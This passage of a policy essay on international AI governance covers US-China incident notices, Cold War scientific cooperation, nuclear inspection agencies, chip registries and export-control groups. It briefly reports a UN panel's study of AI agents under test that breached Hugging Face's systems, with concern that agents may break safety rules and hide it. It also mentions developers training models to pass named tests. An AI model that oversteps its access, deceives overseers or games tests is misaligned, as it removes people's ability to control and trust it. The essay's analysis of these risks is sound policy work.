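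The danger of a notice depends largely on what it contains. The logistics firm needs to know which of its systems the model reached, when, what traces to look for and whether the activity has stopped. It doesn't need the model's weights, its training method or a list of everything else it can do. The nuclear convention similarly concentrates on information that helps other states limit the consequences. Even a brief notice would reveal something about the model's abilities, but the firm might learn that from its own logs anyway.

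Unfixed software flaws are a harder case. Since 2021, Chinese rules have required companies to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within 48 hours, and researchers at the Atlantic Council have found that the state security ministry also receives this information. If an AI model broke into Chinese computers through a program that American hospitals also use, a detailed notice from the United States could give Chinese intelligence a way into those hospitals. The United States also keeps some flaws secret for its own spying, so China would have the same worry about sending notices to Washington. A sensible rule would let the sender withhold details of the flaw until the program's maker had issued a fix, but require it to tell the victim at once which machines to disconnect.

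Staying silent is also risky. If the Chinese firm found the intrusion first and traced it to an American company, China might reasonably suspect espionage. The claim that it was an accident would be more believable if made before the discovery than after. A government could use the channel to pass off deliberate spying as a malfunction, but China would not have to accept the explanation and could keep investigating while the firm fixed the vulnerability.

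## Scientific cooperation between rival states

The United States and China may agree that an American model entered a Chinese company's network but disagree about why it did, or how likely other models are to do the same. Scientists from both countries could study these questions together, much as American and Soviet scientists sometimes worked together during the Cold War.

Scientific cooperation can mean three different activities:

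- In joint assessment, experts review the available evidence and report what they agree on. This costs little money and few secrets, but it can tie a government to conclusions it later regrets. It can give negotiators an agreed set of facts.
- In joint research, scientists produce new results together. This costs more, and each side sees something of the other's staff, equipment and methods. In return, both get data or tools that they have reason to trust.
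- In technique transfer, one side shows the other how to make a dangerous technology safer. The giver loses some secrecy and perhaps an advantage, but the danger can fall as soon as the recipient adopts the technique.

### The 1958 Conference of Experts

In July and August 1958, scientists met in Geneva to work out whether states could monitor a ban on nuclear tests. Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban* describes a single Western team from four countries facing separate delegations from the Soviet Union and three of its allies. Soviet officials regarded the meeting as a formality before a treaty and sent a senior diplomat with their scientists. American officials wanted to find out whether a treaty was feasible, and the State Department sent only three fairly junior observers, according to Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*.

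The experts had little trouble with tests in the air or under water. Underground tests were harder to identify, because only their seismic waves reach distant instruments, and earthquakes produce seismic waves too. An explosion pushes outward in every direction, so the ground should first move upward at every distant station, whereas in an earthquake it should first move downward at some of them. Telling the two apart therefore requires clear readings from several stations.

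The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 monitoring posts. Two American physicists calculated that it would take about 650 stations to identify 90 percent of events as strong as a one-kiloton explosion. The conference recommended a system based on a British compromise. Its 160 to 170 land posts and ten ships were supposed to identify 90 percent of events equivalent to five kilotons or more. The experts did not settle who would decide when inspectors could visit the site of an unexplained event.

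All of this rested on seismic data from one underground nuclear explosion, a 1.7-kiloton American test called Rainier. In October 1958 the United States carried out more underground tests, called Hardtack II, and American seismologists concluded that the Rainier data had been misleading. There seemed to be ten to fifteen times as many earthquakes equivalent to an explosion of a given size as they had thought, and the recommended network would reach 90 percent only at about 20 kilotons. James Fisk, who had led the American delegation in Geneva, told officials that the new data were considerably more reliable, according to the US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*.

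Another American physicist, Albert Latter, then calculated that exploding a bomb in a large underground cavity could make its seismic signal up to 300 times weaker. Soviet officials were outraged that a country supposedly interested in a ban was studying how to evade one. They also refused to consider the Hardtack II data, because the instruments differed from those the conference had specified. When a second group of experts met in late 1959, its three delegations could not agree on joint conclusions and wrote separate ones.

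The revised figures were much too pessimistic. In 1959 an Air Force seismologist, Carl Romney, told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from a five-kiloton explosion. By the early 1970s it was apparent that the number was about zero.

Part of the error came from the formula for converting seismic magnitude, *m*, into explosive yield in kilotons, *Y*. Romney apparently used *m* = 3.9 + (2/3) log *Y*. In 1960 the United States proposed a limit of magnitude 4.75, which is about 19 kilotons by this formula. Later measurements at the main Soviet test site gave *m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log *Y*, so that magnitude corresponded to only 2.5 kilotons there. The proposed limit would have restricted Soviet tests far more than American officials realized.

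The conference was still useful. Formal negotiations on a test ban began ten weeks later, and the arguments over monitoring led the United States to spend far more on seismology than the roughly $0.7 million a year it had spent before. Richards and Zavales report that by the late 1960s monitoring had reached the standard the United States wanted in 1963, although nobody had built the Geneva network.

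A joint assessment of AI could go wrong in the same way if it fixed a number, such as the amount of compute at which models become dangerous, before there was much evidence. Scheduling revisions and agreeing in advance on what kinds of new data to accept would help.

### Antarctica and space

During the International Geophysical Year, which ran from July 1957 to December 1958, scientists from 67 countries made coordinated measurements of the oceans, the atmosphere and the Earth's magnetic field. Twelve of the countries ran research stations in Antarctica, where seven governments claimed territory and some of the claims overlapped. The twelve worked on the understanding that the research would not affect anyone's claim.

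In December 1959 the same twelve countries signed the Antarctic Treaty. It bans military bases, weapons tests and nuclear explosions on the continent, lets each party inspect the others' stations, and leaves the territorial claims frozen. The treaty refers to the Geophysical Year and continues its freedom of research, so the science clearly shaped the text. It is less clear that the science made the treaty possible, because the United States had already proposed some form of international control for Antarctica in 1948, and no government had important forces there to give up.

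Apollo-Soyuz had less political effect. In May 1972, two days before they concluded SALT I, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to dock two of their spacecraft in orbit. Engineers designed a compatible docking mechanism and, because the two cabins had different air pressures, an airlock to connect them. The crews met in space in July 1975. But the United States let the underlying space agreement lapse in 1982 to protest martial law in Poland, and American and Russian spacecraft did not dock again until 1995.

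### Securing Russian nuclear material

The collapse of the Soviet Union left hundreds of tons of plutonium and highly enriched uranium in poorly protected buildings. Soviet security had relied on guards, closed cities and close surveillance of staff, and many sites lacked an accurate inventory. Official American offers of help made slow progress, partly because Moscow did not want foreigners at sites with weapons material.

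The weapons laboratories had better relations. Their directors exchanged visits in early 1992, and in 1994 the US Energy Department let its laboratories contract directly with Russian ones. The United States paid for fences, cameras, computerized inventories, and doorway detectors that sound an alarm if someone carries out nuclear material. Russian specialists did much of the design and installation. At the most sensitive buildings, the Americans sometimes had to accept photographs instead of a visit.

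This modest arrangement dealt directly with a serious danger, although nobody can know how many thefts it prevented. Both governments had good reason to keep the material from terrorists, and better locks on Russian storerooms didn't make Russian missiles more effective. Russia ended most of the cooperation at the end of 2014, after its annexation of Crimea wrecked relations.

Some transfers need much less access. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) notes that the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about weapons.

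### Whether experts make treaties possible

Some political scientists think this kind of contact leads to treaties. In 1992 Peter Haas popularized the term "epistemic community" for a network of recognized experts who share beliefs about what causes a problem and what to do about it. When leaders are unsure about a technical matter, they turn to these experts. If the experts in rival countries already agree, their governments will receive compatible advice.

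The Pugwash conferences are the usual example. They began in 1957 in Pugwash, a Canadian village, and brought Soviet and Western scientists together in private. At a Pugwash meeting in September 1962, American and Soviet scientists proposed sealed, automatic seismic stations that would reduce the need for inspectors. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took up the idea that December and offered to accept three stations on Soviet territory, but the two sides still could not agree on how many inspections to allow.

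Scientists' influence is less clear in the case of missile defense. American scientists argued at a Pugwash meeting in 1964 that if one side built defenses, the other would build more missiles. The Soviet premier was still defending such systems in 1967, but in 1972 his government signed a treaty limiting them. The scientists may have changed Soviet leaders' minds. But by then the two arsenals were roughly equal and missile defenses had proved expensive and unreliable, which could also explain the treaty.

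Skeptics argue that scientific cooperation follows better political relations and does little to cause them. Apollo-Soyuz and the laboratory program fit this view, because both began when relations improved and ended after relations soured. The Geophysical Year and the 1958 conference fit it less well. Sputnik had alarmed Washington the previous autumn, and Khrushchev at first rejected the conference, saying that a test ban was a political question rather than a scientific one.

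The skeptics are probably right that experts seldom create the political will for an agreement, but experts can have a workable design ready when leaders want one, as the automatic stations show. Their involvement does not guarantee a deep agreement. Downs and colleagues cite Haas's own best-known case, the plan to clean up the Mediterranean, as an agreement that governments reached by removing its meaningful restrictions.

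### Joint assessments of AI

The International AI Safety Report is the main attempt so far at a joint assessment of frontier AI. Thirty countries, including the United States and China, backed the idea at a summit in Britain in 2023. Independent experts chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published an interim version in 2024 and the first full report in January 2025. It reviews existing research and makes no policy recommendations, which makes it easy for governments to support. But it can't settle questions that depend on confidential company data.

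The UN General Assembly created a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Its 40 members serve three-year terms and are independent of governments and companies, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. The panel's *Preliminary Report*, published in July 2026, warns chiefly that current safeguards cannot keep up with AI's growing capabilities. It adds that governments that wait for clear evidence may act too late. The panel plans its next annual report for May 2027, in time for the second UN Global Dialogue on AI governance.

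In September 2026 the panel examined a single incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the immediate lesson is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity. The panel is more worried that current training methods may give agents their own goals and lead them to break safety rules deliberately and hide it. Better network security would address the cybersecurity failure, but preventing such behavior might require developers to change how they train models.

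The panel's brief appeared within months of the incident, which is fast for an international body. But no government has to accept its findings, and the United States voted against appointing the panel's members. The scientists in Geneva in 1958 were official delegates, so their conclusions went straight into negotiations, which made them awkward for either side to revise. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* describes the underlying difficulty: scientists need freedom from political influence to be credible, but governments need assessments that take account of political realities.

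### What rivals could share

Bucknall and colleagues ask which kinds of technical safety work rivals could do together without much risk. They consider whether the work could advance the world's most capable AI, help a rival catch up, expose other sensitive information, or give someone a chance to do harm, for example by planting a hidden flaw in shared software.

| Area of cooperation | Advances frontier AI | Helps a rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Allows harmful action |
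|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols and best practices | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Shared infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

They conclude that verification and protocols are the most suitable areas. Verification covers methods for checking claims about AI, such as how much compute a training run used. Protocols include a common definition of an AI incident, which the US-Chinese channel still lacks.

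The ratings are informed judgments rather than measurements, and several depend on the partners avoiding the sensitive part of an area. For example, protocols rate as minimal partly because states can leave out anything that touches national security. Bucknall and colleagues also do not compare the benefits. Writing down well-known practices is safe partly because it reveals nothing new, but it may achieve less for the same reason.

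Cooperation on verification looks more valuable. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that nuclear inspectors could rely on physical measurements that trained experts could check. For example, the sensor that identified banned missiles under the 1987 treaty measured neutrons. No comparable method exists for detecting harmful AI behavior before it happens. Rivals would also have more reason to trust a method they developed together than one that either developed alone.

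### Safety research that also improves capabilities

A common objection to sharing safety research is that it often makes AI more capable, so it would help a rival compete. This is a serious problem for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training then favors the kind they prefer. Developers can use it to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, but it also makes the model better at following instructions. A lab that shared an unpublished improvement to the method would probably help its competitor build a better product. Sharing the basic method would give a rival little advantage, because it has been public for years.

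The objection has little force against methods for proving how much compute a training run used, because these wouldn't make the resulting model any better. They could still reveal details of a country's hardware, and a partner might insert a secret way to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing these tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

Evaluations are a mixed case. To find out whether a model can do something dangerous, testers try to get its best performance, and their techniques may also improve it at other tasks. Telling a model to "think step by step" was useful to testers, and some developers later built the technique into their products.

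### The distillation dispute

The dispute over distillation has made any kind of sharing harder to defend in Washington. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. The most detailed official accusations are in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and three other Chinese companies of taking billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from American models, often through intermediaries that disguised who was asking. They say the Chinese government probably knew.

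China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded and said the two countries should cooperate more (ABC News, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, 2026). The commerce ministry described distillation as a common and neutral technique and threatened countermeasures if the United States used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026). In July, the commerce ministry had said that many American companies distilled Chinese models (CNA, *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples*, 2026).

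There is good evidence that Chinese organizations train models on the outputs of American models. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters story, draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and describes increasingly sophisticated methods for doing this. The two governments mainly disagree about whether it is theft or normal competition.

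If the advisory is right, Chinese companies obtained valuable capabilities by using commercial products, without any scientific exchange. Refusing to work with China on compute verification would not have stopped them. Despite the dispute, the two governments agreed on an incident channel later the same month, as Wu reported.

It does create a practical problem for joint evaluations, which Bucknall and colleagues rated in 2025, before the advisory. Testers need to send a model many questions and study its answers, and a company that wants to copy the model does much the same. The agencies also advise American companies to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation. A Chinese safety team that triggered this defense could end up testing answers that ordinary users never see. Joint testing would therefore need an exemption from such defenses and a cap on queries to limit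 how much training data the testers could collect.

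## Standard-setting bodies and inspection agencies

Joint testing would also require the two governments to agree on which tests a model must pass and who confirms the results. States have given similar jobs to inspection agencies and to standard-setting bodies, whose common rules each state applies through its own laws.

The label doesn't reveal much about what a body may actually do, so it helps to compare powers.

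| Body | Writes rules | Audits states | Inspects sites | Reports breaches | Imposes costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA (nuclear material) | Some, though its inspection rights come from agreements with each state | Yes, against the state's own declarations | Yes | To its board, which can go to the UN Security Council | Very few, such as ending technical help |
| ICAO (civil aviation) | Yes | Yes | Only to see how well the state supervises its airlines and airports | To other governments, and partly in public | No |
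| FATF (money laundering) | Yes | Yes, using experts from other countries | No | In public lists | Indirectly, by asking states to restrict dealings |
| Basel Committee (banking) | Yes | Reviews its members' regulations | No | In published reviews | No |

None of the four bodies can fine a country or shut down a facility. The serious consequences come from other governments, or from businesses that stop dealing with the country.

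### How the IAEA got its powers

Governments founded the IAEA in 1957, largely to spread civilian nuclear technology. Its early safeguards covered particular items, such as a reactor that one country had sold to another on condition that inspectors could visit. The buyer could build a second reactor and keep inspectors out of it.

The NPT, which took effect in 1970, closed that gap by requiring members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. But routine inspections under these "comprehensive" agreements still covered only agreed points in facilities the state had declared. Iraq took advantage of this. Inspectors regularly visited the Tuwaitha site near Baghdad and found the declared material in order, while Iraq worked on enriching uranium in other buildings, some at the same site. The IAEA learned how large the program was only after the 1991 Gulf War,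 when the Security Council gave inspectors much wider access.

In 1997 the agency's board approved a model Additional Protocol. A state that accepts it must also declare activities such as mining uranium and making centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice and wipe surfaces for microscopic traces of nuclear material.

The protocol is voluntary, which limits what the agency can conclude. In 2024, 137 of the 182 states with comprehensive agreements had a protocol, according to Energy Jobline's *IAEA Applied Safeguards for 190 States* (2025). The agency concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in only 75 of those 137 states. For another 61, it could conclude this only about declared material, because it was still evaluating whether they had undeclared material or activities.

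### How inspectors check that nothing is missing

Inspectors work somewhat like auditors. As NTI's *Understanding IAEA Safeguards* explains, the state measures the material that it receives, produces, ships and loses, and sends the IAEA a report, which inspectors then verify. For each facility, the material unaccounted for is:

opening stock + receipts and production − shipments and known losses − closing stock

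The gap between the recorded and measured amounts of nuclear material is rarely zero, because measurements are imprecise and some material sticks to pipes. Inspectors have to decide whether the gap is too large for measurement error to explain. Between visits, seals and cameras show whether anyone has moved anything.

The IAEA looks for the loss of a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, roughly the amount that could be enough for a bomb. It uses 8 kilograms for plutonium and 25 kilograms of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. It aims to detect a loss of highly enriched uranium within one month, as it reminded Iran after the military attacks on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 (IAEA 2025). The method works only while the state lets inspectors in. By November, inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities, the agency's director general told its board (IAEA 2025),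 but Iran had not restored full inspections.

Inspectors can detect theft without measuring everything. Suppose a store holds 1,000 sealed cans, each with 1 kilogram of plutonium. A thief who wants 8 kilograms has to empty eight cans. If inspectors measure 250 cans at random, the chance that they miss all eight is about 0.75 to the eighth power, or 10 percent, so they have a 90 percent chance of catching the theft.

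Plants that handle nuclear material in liquid or powder form are harder to inspect. If a plant separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and its operators measure it to within 1 percent, their accounts could be off by 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities, even if nobody has stolen any.

IAEA inspections detected a false declaration by North Korea. In 1992 the government declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors' samples contained americium, which builds up as plutonium ages, in proportions that pointed to several operations in different years. The IAEA asked to see two suspected waste sites, which American satellite photographs had helped to identify. North Korea refused and in March 1993 announced that it would leave the NPT. The agency's board reported the case to the Security Council, and North Korea tested a nuclear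 bomb in 2006.

The IAEA does this work on a modest budget. Its *Programa y Presupuesto para 2026-2027* puts regular operating funds at €436.1 million, a small fraction of the price of one large AI data center. The agency has roughly 2,500 staff, including a few hundred inspectors. In 2024 it carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 facilities and other locations. But its funding depends on members' dues. The European Union's June statement, *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), said that more than half of members had not yet paid, including some of the largest contributors, and that the agency could cover its operations only until mid-August.

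### Why states follow rules that nobody can enforce

ICAO sets minimum standards for aviation safety, but a state can depart from a standard by notifying ICAO that it will do something different. ICAO also audits how well each government supervises its airlines and airports, though it cannot ground a plane. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) explains that the US Federal Aviation Administration assesses for itself whether other countries meet ICAO standards and can keep out the airlines of those that do not. China and the European Union have related policies.

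In 2015, after an ICAO audit found serious weaknesses in Thailand's aviation regulator, Japan and South Korea blocked new flights by Thai airlines, and the United States later downgraded the country's rating. Thailand created a new aviation authority and reexamined its airlines. ICAO withdrew its warning in 2017, but the United States did not restore the rating until 2025.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries set up in 1989, relies on public lists to enforce its recommendations on money laundering, which are not legally binding. Experts from other countries evaluate each state's laws and whether officials apply them. States with serious weaknesses go on a "grey list", and the worst go on a blacklist, where Myanmar joined Iran and North Korea in 2022. Banks then examine customers from listed countries more closely or drop them. In a 2021 IMF working paper, Mizuho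 Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP.

The Basel Committee has no legal authority. Central bankers from the main industrial economies created it in 1974, and in 1988 it set a standard that internationally active banks should hold capital of at least 8 percent of their risk-weighted assets. More than 100 countries eventually adopted this standard. Their governments wanted stable banks, and they also knew that regulators in New York and London could make it hard for foreign banks that fell short to do business there.

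States therefore follow such rules partly because they find them useful and partly because they want access to large markets. The second motive is strongest for countries that would lose more from exclusion than the large markets would. The United States, the European Union and Britain have all delayed parts of the latest Basel standards, and nobody could have shut out their banks.

Compliance also does not guarantee safety. In June 2007 British regulators allowed the mortgage lender Northern Rock to calculate its capital needs under new Basel rules. By that measure it had more capital than it needed, so it raised its dividend. That September its depositors lined up to withdraw their savings.

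### Who discovers the cheating

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) examines five security arrangements: the IAEA, the START treaties, the Biological Weapons Convention, the Wassenaar Arrangement on exports, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). For each, it covers the powers, governance and one case of noncompliance.

The OPCW has the strongest inspection power. Any member can request a "challenge inspection" of another, and the accused state cannot refuse. The organization's council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters majority within 12 hours. Yet no member has ever requested one, perhaps because a wrong accusation would be embarrassing and could invite an accusation in return.

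Seat allocation and voting rules matter too. The IAEA reserves 13 of its board's 35 seats for countries with advanced nuclear technology, and the OPCW reserves council seats for countries with large chemical industries. Neither body lets one member block ordinary decisions. The Wassenaar Arrangement, by contrast, requires consensus, which has allowed Russia to obstruct updates to the group's control lists.

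Wasil and colleagues conclude that agreements on AI will need robust verification. Their five cases support this only indirectly, because routine inspections did not first uncover the problem in any of them. An exiled opposition group revealed Iran's secret nuclear program in 2002, and defectors revealed the Soviet biological weapons program. Syria's chemical attacks had victims and witnesses. Russia itself announced that it was suspending New START, and it obstructed the Wassenaar lists in meetings.

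Inspectors were still important in Iran, where the IAEA could visit the sites and confirm that the government had broken its obligations. That finding led to UN sanctions and eventually to the 2015 nuclear deal. Five cases in which something went wrong also cannot show how many violations inspections deterred, but they do suggest that an AI agency would need ways to receive tips from whistleblowers and intelligence services, as well as scheduled visits.

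The record on enforcement is weaker. The IAEA and the OPCW can refer serious breaches to the Security Council, where Russia's veto protected Syria. The United States and China, the two countries that matter most for AI, also have vetoes, so an AI agency that sent its findings to the Council could not expect it to act against either of them.

### An IAEA for AI

In *Global AI governance*, Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) list UN Secretary-General António Guterres, British prime minister Rishi Sunak and OpenAI's Sam Altman among those who called for a new AI body modeled on institutions such as the IPCC and the IAEA. In 2023, Altman and two colleagues proposed that projects above some level of capability or computing power should be subject to an international authority that could inspect systems, test them against safety standards and require audits.

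*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a less powerful Advanced AI Governance Organization, which would set standards, help countries meet them and perhaps monitor their compliance. It adds that some observers have asked whether large data centers might also need to be inspected.

AI inspectors would need something to count in place of uranium. Trager and colleagues think compute may be the easiest input to control, because a chip held by one company is unavailable to others. They suggest exploring a registry of AI chip owners, with a unique identifier for each chip.

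With a complete registry, missing chips could be easier to notice than missing plutonium. Suppose a country has registered a million chips and a secret project needs 10,000 of them. An inspector who asked to see 230 registered chips, chosen at random, would have about a 90 percent chance of picking at least one that was gone. This check would not reveal chips that had never been registered, just as inspections of declared sites in Iraq did not reveal the undeclared buildings.

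The comparison with uranium also fails in a more basic way. A material balance works because removing uranium leaves less of it behind, whereas copying a trained model leaves the original in place. Trager and colleagues also note that running a model takes much less computing power than creating it. In this respect chips are more like centrifuges than uranium. Inspectors could track the equipment that makes the dangerous product but would have great difficulty tracking the product itself.

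An AI agency would also have to lower its threshold as algorithms improved, probably every year or so, whereas the IAEA has used 8 kilograms of plutonium as its yardstick for decades. Each reduction would subject more projects to inspections that their governments had not expected.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization based on ICAO, the FATF and the UN's shipping agency. It would certify countries rather than companies or AI projects. National regulators would license and monitor their own developers, and the organization would check whether those regulators met an agreed minimum standard. Countries without the staff to monitor companies could ask the organization to do it.

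Participating states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to sell those countries specialized chips. If certification required a state to apply these bans, a government that exempted a friendly country would risk losing its own certification.

The main attraction is that foreign officials would not need to enter the laboratories. An auditor from China would examine how American regulators worked, without access to the models. That greatly reduces the exposure that makes inspections hard to accept, but the auditor also learns less. American aviation oversight scored well in ICAO's audits while the regulator was leaving much of the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing. Two of those aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

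The threat of lost trade is also less useful here than in aviation. It might persuade a small country with a new AI industry, but the United States has already used part of this penalty against China by restricting chip sales. Neither country could easily stop importing everything the other had made with the help of AI. Such a ban would be harder to enforce than one on airliners, whose country of origin is known, because customs officers cannot tell from looking at a car which AI model helped design its brakes.

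The proposal leaves out AI that governments build for their armed forces or intelligence services. Trager and colleagues expect military limits to take longer and think civilian rules could provide useful practice. Starting with civilian rules is reasonable, but a country could be fully certified even if its most dangerous system belonged to its defense ministry.

### Whether there are tests for a standard to name

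A certificate is of little use unless the standard behind it specifies what to check. International bodies have published standards for AI, but the best known, ISO/IEC 42001, mainly concerns how an organization manages risk and does not specify what a model must be unable to do. Roberts and colleagues add that companies, whose experts help write the standards, have little to gain from strict ones.

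How to test frontier models remains unsettled. Tanner and colleagues report that in 2026 the International AI Safety Report and the UN's scientific panel both identified gaps in how developers measure risks before release. In June a US order set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to a model before release, but the order doesn't specify what officials should test. In July a Chinese government research academy launched an initiative to pool testing methods internationally, which suggests that Beijing also sees the need.

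States could already agree on procedures, such as protecting model weights, testing for certain dangerous abilities before release and keeping records that a regulator can examine. They are not ready to agree on a score that would show a model is safe.

The Basel Committee set its 8 percent capital requirement without being certain that it was the right level. The number was largely a compromise, but it gave regulators a common minimum that they could later revise. Banks responded by moving into assets whose risk the formula understated. AI developers would have a similar incentive to train models to do well on whichever tests an AI standard specified.

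### The case against a new agency

Roberts and colleagues consider proposals for a powerful new institution politically unrealistic. They cite competition over AI, the struggles of existing international institutions, and disagreement among states about which problems to address first. They would strengthen the bodies that already work on AI and improve coordination among them. *International AI Institutions* similarly warns that comparisons with organizations founded decades ago may underestimate how much global governance has changed, since states now often extend existing institutions instead of creating new ones.

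This is good advice for many uses of AI. Aviation authorities, for example, are better placed than a new agency to judge cockpit software. But existing bodies have a weak record too, as Roberts and colleagues show. All 193 members of UNESCO adopted its recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, but by 2023 fewer than a quarter had worked with UNESCO to put the proposed tools into practice. No existing body is responsible for checking frontier developers. Roberts and colleagues also note that agreement among China, the European Union and the United States might be enough to reduce the main risks, which favors a small arrangement over leaving the task to many organizations.

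### Where the institutions stood in late 2026

By late 2026, the international bodies devoted to AI could discuss it, study it, test models with consent, or propose standards, but they could not inspect anyone.

The closest thing to a technical staff was the network of national AI safety institutes, which nine countries and the European Union launched in November 2024. The institutes have run joint tests of models to compare their methods. At the end of 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It could eventually supply the tests that a standard needs, but China was not a founder, and the members have no authority over one another's companies.

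The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance has the widest membership and very little power. All 193 UN members could take part in its first session, in Geneva in July 2026. In the consultations beforehand, according to Tanner and colleagues, governments' top priority was help with building their own AI capacity, while most other groups put safety first. The second session will take place in New York in May 2027, and the General Assembly has not authorized any after that.

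China has gone furthest toward a formal organization. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and a year later 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia, signed its founding agreement (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026). More countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Togo, signed on July 31 (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). China's legislature ratified the agreement on November 6 (Xinhua, *China passes law against cross-border corruption*, 2026). Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesman said that China was the first to ratify, that the organization had 38 founding members and that work to get it running was continuing, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026).

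The organization will have its headquarters in Shanghai. Its main functions are to harmonize technical standards, make AI systems work together and support open-source software, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from RCC, an association of mostly post-Soviet communications agencies. The list does not include inspections or audits. The spokesman also said the organization would focus on practical cooperation and training for developing countries, many of which may welcome that more than another forum on catastrophic risk. If members buy Chinese models and equipment, the organization's standards could spread through trade, much as aviation rules did. But the United States is not a member, so those standards would not reach most of the world's frontier developers.

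## Informal groups of supplier states

The countries that produce a technology can also restrict it through a supplier group, an informal arrangement with no treaty or formal organization. Members agree on a list of items that need a government license for export, but each country decides for itself whether to approve a sale. If a country controls exports alone, a buyer it turns away may find the same item elsewhere. Members try to prevent this by controlling the same items and telling each other about the sales they refuse.

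### How members avoid undercutting each other

Suppose a trading company orders a large fermenter, which can grow bacteria for vaccines or weapons, from a German manufacturer. The German licensing office suspects a weapons program, refuses an export license and notifies the other members of the Australia Group, which covers chemical and biological items. The company then places the same order with a Japanese manufacturer. Under the Australia Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015), Japan may approve the sale only after consulting Germany.

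Japan could still go ahead after the consultation, and the group could not punish it. The rule also applies only to an essentially identical item for the same recipient, so the company might get around it by ordering under another name. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and dual-use goods, has a weaker rule that lets a member make a sale another has refused and inform the others afterwards.

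The more suppliers there are, the harder it is to block a suspicious order. Suppose each supplier has a 90 percent chance of refusing the order, independently of the others. The chance that all of them refuse is about 73 percent (0.9³) with three suppliers, but about 12 percent with twenty. Refusal notices improve these odds, because a government that knows of an earlier refusal is more likely to refuse too. But suppliers outside the group usually don't receive the notices.

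### Five groups and their records

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) was the earliest and strictest of the five main groups. The United States and its allies used it to keep arms and militarily useful goods from the Soviet bloc. A member generally needed the consent of all the others to make an exception for a listed item. American pressure also helped maintain the controls. A 1951 US law threatened to end aid to countries that allowed such exports, according to Just Security's *It Takes More Than Two to Tango* (2026).

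The four groups that exist today cannot veto individual sales. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, they operate by consensus, so the rules or lists can change only if every member agrees.

| Group | Members | What it lists | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom (1949–1994) | 17 at the end | Arms, nuclear items and advanced industrial goods | Restricted Soviet purchases, with some serious leaks |
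| Nuclear Suppliers Group (since 1975) | 48, including the United States, Russia and China | Nuclear material and equipment, and since 1992 dual-use goods | Made full IAEA inspections a condition of supply, then exempted India |
| Australia Group (since 1985) | 42 states and the EU, without Russia or China | Chemicals, germs, toxins and related equipment | Updates its lists most reliably |
| Missile Technology Control Regime (since 1987) | 35, including Russia but not China | Missiles, drones and their parts | Helped end Argentina's Condor missile project, but could not stop North Korean sales |
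| Wassenaar Arrangement (since 1996) | 42, including Russia but not China | Conventional arms and dual-use goods | Detailed lists, but Russia blocks many additions |

CoCom's best-known failure came in the early 1980s, when the Japanese company Toshiba Machine sold a Leningrad shipyard large computer-controlled milling machines that could shape quieter submarine propellers. Kongsberg, a Norwegian arms company, supplied the controllers. The exporters' license application falsely described the machines as simpler models that CoCom did not restrict. An employee of a trading company involved in the deal informed CoCom in 1985, but Japanese officials at first found nothing wrong, and the case became public only in 1987.

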